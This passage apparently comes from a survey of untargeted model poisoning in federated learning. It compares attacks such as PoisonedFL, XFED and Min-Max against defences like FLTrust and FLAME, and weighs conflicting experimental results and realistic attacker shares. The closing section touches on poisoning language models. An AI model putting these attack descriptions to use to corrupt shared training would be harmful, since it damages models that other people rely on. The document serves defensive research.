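More groups would raise the limit, but each model would then learn from fewer clients, and an attacker who can easily add fake clients could still exceed any fixed limit. In the main PoisonedFL experiments, 240 of the 1,440 clients were fake. To guarantee even a unanimous prediction, the server would need at least 481 groups of about three clients each. Xie and colleagues used ten groups, for which the guarantee covers far fewer than 240 fake clients, so PoisonedFL's success against FLCert doesn't contradict it.

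A certificate may also cover only one kind of attack. CRFL, which limits the norm of the global model's parameters and adds noise to them, is certified against certain backdoors. In Wu and colleagues' cross-device tests, it reached 38.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the untargeted Fang attack, about the same as plain averaging.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. Three clients might send 1, 1 and 1, or 10, −4 and −3. Both sets sum to 3, so the server can't distinguish them, although their medians are 1 and −3. FLTrust, FedGraM, EnCAgg and StratFL all evaluate clients individually, so none of them can run on the sum alone.

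The server could run a robust rule on encrypted updates, but Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that sorting, clustering and even comparing two numbers take much more computation when they must not reveal anything about the data. They list systems that combine encryption or joint computation with rules similar to Multi-Krum or FLTrust, and one that relies on trusted hardware. In their own system, the server can read every update, because they judged that solving privacy, robustness and verification together was too much for one paper.

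Some defences need less information about individual updates. If FLCert's server averages the updates within each group, it needs only the sum of each group's updates. Clients can also prove that their updates obey a fixed limit without revealing the updates, which would allow a form of norm bounding.

Secure aggregation, in which each client masks its update before sending it, makes the graph autoencoder attacks harder because they need other clients' updates, which an eavesdropper can no longer read. PoisonedFL and MPAF need only the global model, which every selected client still receives.

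## How strong the experimental evidence is

All results so far come from simulations, in which researchers choose the clients, the data, the aggregation rule and the number of attackers. These choices can affect the results more than the attack does, as two conflicting tests of PoisonedFL show.

### Two tests of PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL, which pushes the model along one random sign vector throughout training, breaks FLTrust and FLAME. On MNIST, it raised the error rate from 3.4% to 88.7% under FLTrust and from 2.9% to 88.6% under FLAME. *XFED*, which compares PoisonedFL with its own attack, reports that PoisonedFL's impact on MNIST was only 7.2 points under FLTrust and 3.6 under FLAME.

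The results also disagree for other defences. The next table shows the impact of PoisonedFL in percentage points. The "original" figures come from the tests by Xie and colleagues, with impact calculated as the rise in the error rate, and the "later" figures come from the tests in *XFED*.

| Defence | MNIST, original | MNIST, later | Purchase, original | Purchase, later, all clients each round | Purchase, later, 1% of clients each round |
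|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.9 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 53.8 | 35.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 62.5 | 4.7 | 41.4 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

In both sets of tests, PoisonedFL ruins a model trained with plain averaging. On the Purchase dataset, the results for the median and trimmed mean also roughly match. The results for FLTrust conflict in every setting, and on MNIST the results conflict for every robust defence included in both sets of tests.

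The MNIST experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Original | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,200 genuine and 240 fake | 100, with 20% malicious |
| Clients per round | about 144 | all |
| Rounds | 6,000 | 275 |
| Training data | moderately non-IID, 50 examples per genuine client | IID, 600 examples per client |
| Network | small convolutional network | fully connected network |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 1 |
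| Accuracy without attack, plain averaging | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| PoisonedFL settings | c starts at 8, 50-round window, reduction factor 0.7 | not stated |

Some of these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. The attacker controlled at least as large a share of clients in the later test, and Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL worked equally well on IID data.

**Client sampling** could explain the results for Multi-Krum. In some rounds, the server may sample too many malicious clients for Multi-Krum to handle, which would help any attack. On Purchase, the attack's impact under Multi-Krum was much higher when the server sampled clients, but the impact of MPAF, a much cruder attack, also rose, from 3.5 to 45.2 points. Xie and colleagues' test of the sampling rate doesn't show whether sampling is the cause, because they ran out of memory for Multi-Krum with all clients taking part.

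**The number of rounds** is a better explanation for the FLTrust results. PoisonedFL's effect accumulates over time, and 275 rounds contain only five and a half of its 50-round windows. Longer training may also make FLTrust worse at telling malicious updates from honest ones, because a random direction stands out less once honest updates align poorly with the server's. The models in *XFED* seem to have stopped earlier in training, since their accuracy on Purchase without an attack was about 75%, compared with 91% in the original tests. However, *XFED* also includes a 1,000-round experiment on phone sensor data in which PoisonedFL had no effect under FLTrust or FLAME. That experiment used logistic regression with 30 clients, so it doesn't rule out an effect of training length on larger networks.

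**PoisonedFL's settings** may also have contributed to its failures. *XFED* calls the attack highly sensitive to parameter choices but doesn't state the values it used or report a test of this sensitivity. A badly chosen scaling factor could explain the failures against Multi-Krum, which rejects updates too far from the others, but not those against FLTrust, which rescales every update to the same length.

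The two papers may use different versions of FLAME. Xie and colleagues cluster the clients' models by angle, as in the original design, while *XFED* describes FLAME as removing updates that are too far from the global model. A distance test could easily detect an update eight times as long as the last global change, but clustering by angle might miss it because the update might hardly alter the angle of the whole model.

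But the results in *XFED* don't look like those of a distance test. Its two versions of the XFED attack use the same formula for the length of the perturbation, yet only one did much damage under FLAME on MNIST. The code may therefore not match the description. The papers' results for Min-Max under FLAME also conflict, this time in the opposite direction. Min-Max had no effect in the original tests, where the attacker could see every honest update, but had an impact of 34 points in *XFED*, where the attacker couldn't.

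Another reason to replicate *XFED* is that it reports identical Fashion-MNIST figures, to two decimal places, for two different networks under Min-Max, the Fang attack and A Little Is Enough. The figures match with plain averaging, the median and Multi-Krum. Separate runs would hardly ever match this closely, so a copying error seems likely. The figures for PoisonedFL do differ between the networks.

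A fairly simple experiment could settle most of this. It would run the original PoisonedFL implementation, with its published settings, for 6,000 rounds in the MNIST set-up from *XFED*, using one agreed version of FLTrust. If the attack succeeded by round 275, the problem would lie in how *XFED* implemented the attack or the defence. If it succeeded only later, training length would be the explanation. If it never succeeded, the next step would be to change the number of clients, the data per client and the network one at a time. Recording how much trust the fake clients received in each round would also show how an update in a random direction gets past FLTrust, which is unclear from the published averages.

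Recording the best model from any round would also help. Xie and colleagues report the final error, and *XFED* averages accuracy over the last 10% of rounds. A server that tests its models could return to an earlier one, so both papers may overstate the damage to such a server.

### The 2025 benchmark

*SoK* introduces no new attack or defence, so Zhang and colleagues have less reason to favour one. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data. Clients either sent an update after every training step or made several passes over their data first, giving 2,040 combinations in total. All clients took part in every round.

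The benchmark doesn't include MPAF, PoisonedFL or XFED, so it can't resolve the conflict. But its code is modular, and adding PoisonedFL would be a sensible way to run the deciding experiment.

Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each of them, averaged across the defences, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
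|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Inner product manipulation (reverses the honest mean) | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Fang attack | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| Mimic (copies one honest client) | 93.7 | 65.5 |

The simplest attacks, Gaussian noise and sign flipping, did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than Min-Max and Min-Sum, even though they need no knowledge of the aggregation rule or the honest updates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that too many constraints for evading detection can weaken an attack. *FedReview* criticised Min-Max on similar grounds.

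The Fang attack was among the strongest on CIFAR-10. The benchmark describes only the version built for Krum, and it has an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule assume one at random. If the benchmark used the Krum version throughout, a wrong guess weakens the attack less than Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claimed.

The published averages for each attack also don't show whether it works under every defence or only a few, which is what an attacker who doesn't know the rule most needs to know. Suppose accuracy without an attack is 75%. An attack that reduces it to 10% under five of 17 defences and does nothing under the others leaves an average of about 56%. So does an attack that reduces accuracy by 19 percentage points under every defence. The first attack works only if the server uses one of those five defences.

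The results for Min-Max depend heavily on the setting. When clients sent an update after every step on MNIST, the attack reduced average accuracy from 97% to 87% with IID data and from 94% to 28% with non-IID data. This supports the argument that a wide spread of honest updates helps the attacker. When clients trained for several local passes on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on average, even though half of those tests used non-IID data.

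Among the defences, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy under model poisoning, with 92% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. Divide-and-conquer came second, with 83% and 70%. Plain averaging reached 62% and 57%. On MNIST, it did better than Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan, which averaged between 56% and 59%.

In a separate MNIST test with the strongest attacks, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by about 1% under FLTrust and divide-and-conquer, 20% under FLAME and 35% under Krum. The FLTrust result would be more convincing if the benchmark had included PoisonedFL, the attack most often reported to break FLTrust.

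### How many clients an attacker could control

Most of these experiments make about 20% of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the share is far smaller in production systems, because taking over real devices is expensive. The usual reply is that an attacker can create fake clients instead, and Xie and colleagues point out that a laptop can emulate many phones.

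*Fake or Compromised?* argues that these two positions describe different systems. Research on compromised clients typically assumes that the attacker controls less than 1% of all clients, while research on fake clients assumes more than 10%. Large applications such as Gboard and Siri have protections against fake clients, so the 1% figure suits them better. Attackers could control more than 10% of clients in systems that are built on less secure third-party software or trained on data from a social network with many fake accounts.

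The paper also proposes a hybrid attacker, who might target networks of cameras or routers. This attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated data to many fake clients. The fake clients can then run attacks that begin with honest training.

How well this works depends on the quality of the generated data. Xie and colleagues used a similar method on MNIST, reconstructing training images from the first 40 global models. A classifier trained on the reconstructed images had an error rate of only 10% on real ones, but attacks based on the reconstructions were weak. Under the median, the Min-Max attack produced an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.7% without an attack and 8.5% when the attacker could see the honest updates. Under FLTrust, it produced an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 3.4% without an attack and 12.6% with access to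 honest updates. Results that assume such access may therefore be a poor guide to what fake clients could achieve.

*XFED* defends the 20% figure by arguing that malware could infect many devices without any contact between them, and it describes a hypothetical attack on Gboard. The malware campaigns it cites are real, but it gives no evidence that any of them infected 20% of an application's users.

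Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested model poisoning with a low share of compromised clients in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*. They considered a share of at most 1% realistic for model poisoning and 5% for data poisoning. Their attackers didn't know the aggregation rule and used A Little Is Enough, Min-Max or Min-Sum. The attacks had a negligible effect on a model that detects Android malware and reduced the accuracy of one that detects spam text messages by up to 1.52 points. With trimmed mean, the spam model lost 0.09 points.

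The 1.52-point loss is minor as a change in accuracy, as Bi and colleagues say, but it may have more than doubled the spam model's mistakes. The model had a precision and recall of about 99% without an attack. If its error rate was about 1%, the attack raised it to about 2.5%.

A rough calculation shows why the share of malicious values matters so much under a robust rule. Suppose the server uses the median and the honest values of a parameter are normally distributed. If 20% of the values in a round are malicious and all lie above the honest ones, the median rises by about 0.32 standard deviations. If 1% are malicious, it rises by about 0.013, which is 25 times less. Honest training pulls the model back every round, so shifts that small may never accumulate. If the server samples clients, the attacker will also miss many rounds.

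Under plain averaging, by contrast, Cao and Gong ruined the model with only 1% fake clients. According to *XFED*, Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Cao and Gong's result suggests that this is true only if malicious clients are much rarer than 1%, or if something else limits the size of updates. *XFED* rejects the conclusion, but its main experiments use 20% malicious clients, so they don't test the conclusion at the proportions Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

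### The rules that deployed systems use

Attacks on hidden robust rules matter most if real servers use such rules. *Fake or Compromised?* states that plain averaging is the only rule used in practice, because it is efficient, while Bi and colleagues say only that it is the most common. Both papers are from 2024, and neither surveys operators. An operator with a secret rule would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exist.

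If a server uses plain averaging, an attacker hardly needs methods for handling an unknown rule, because sending large random vectors does just as much damage. The results for robust rules therefore mainly concern systems that operators might build in response to such attacks.

Operators may not have built these defences yet partly because of the computing time they need. Zhang and colleagues timed each defence on a small MNIST network. Most of the simpler robust rules, including Krum and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging. Divide-and-conquer, one of the best defences in their ranking, took 735 times as long. FLTrust was faster than most of the detection methods. These figures cover only the server's aggregation step, which may be a small part of total training time, but aggregation takes longer with more clients and larger models.

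### Small models and image datasets

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. The benchmark trains LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues trained networks with just two convolutional layers on images, and still ran into memory limits with 16 graphics cards because the server has to hold and compare many clients' updates at once.

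The choice of network can greatly change an attack's measured impact. In *XFED*, PoisonedFL had an impact of 38 points on Fashion-MNIST under SignGuard with a three-layer network but only 4 points with AlexNet. Even networks with the same name may not be comparable across papers. AlexNet reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack in *XFED*, but less than 70% in the experiments of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr and in those of Jin and colleagues.

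There is much less evidence about language models. Cai and colleagues ran a targeted attack on a small one, DistilBERT, with only six clients. Bi and colleagues used untargeted attacks on text in their spam experiment, but their model only had to choose between two classes. Neither experiment shows how much an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule could damage a model that generates text.

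Results for image classifiers may not carry over to large language models. El Mhamdi and colleagues' argument about distance limits implies that larger models are more vulnerable. But many of a large model's parameters may barely affect its output, so much of a random push to the parameters could have little effect. Researchers would also need a different measure of damage, because a model that writes text has no single accuracy from which to calculate the attack impact.
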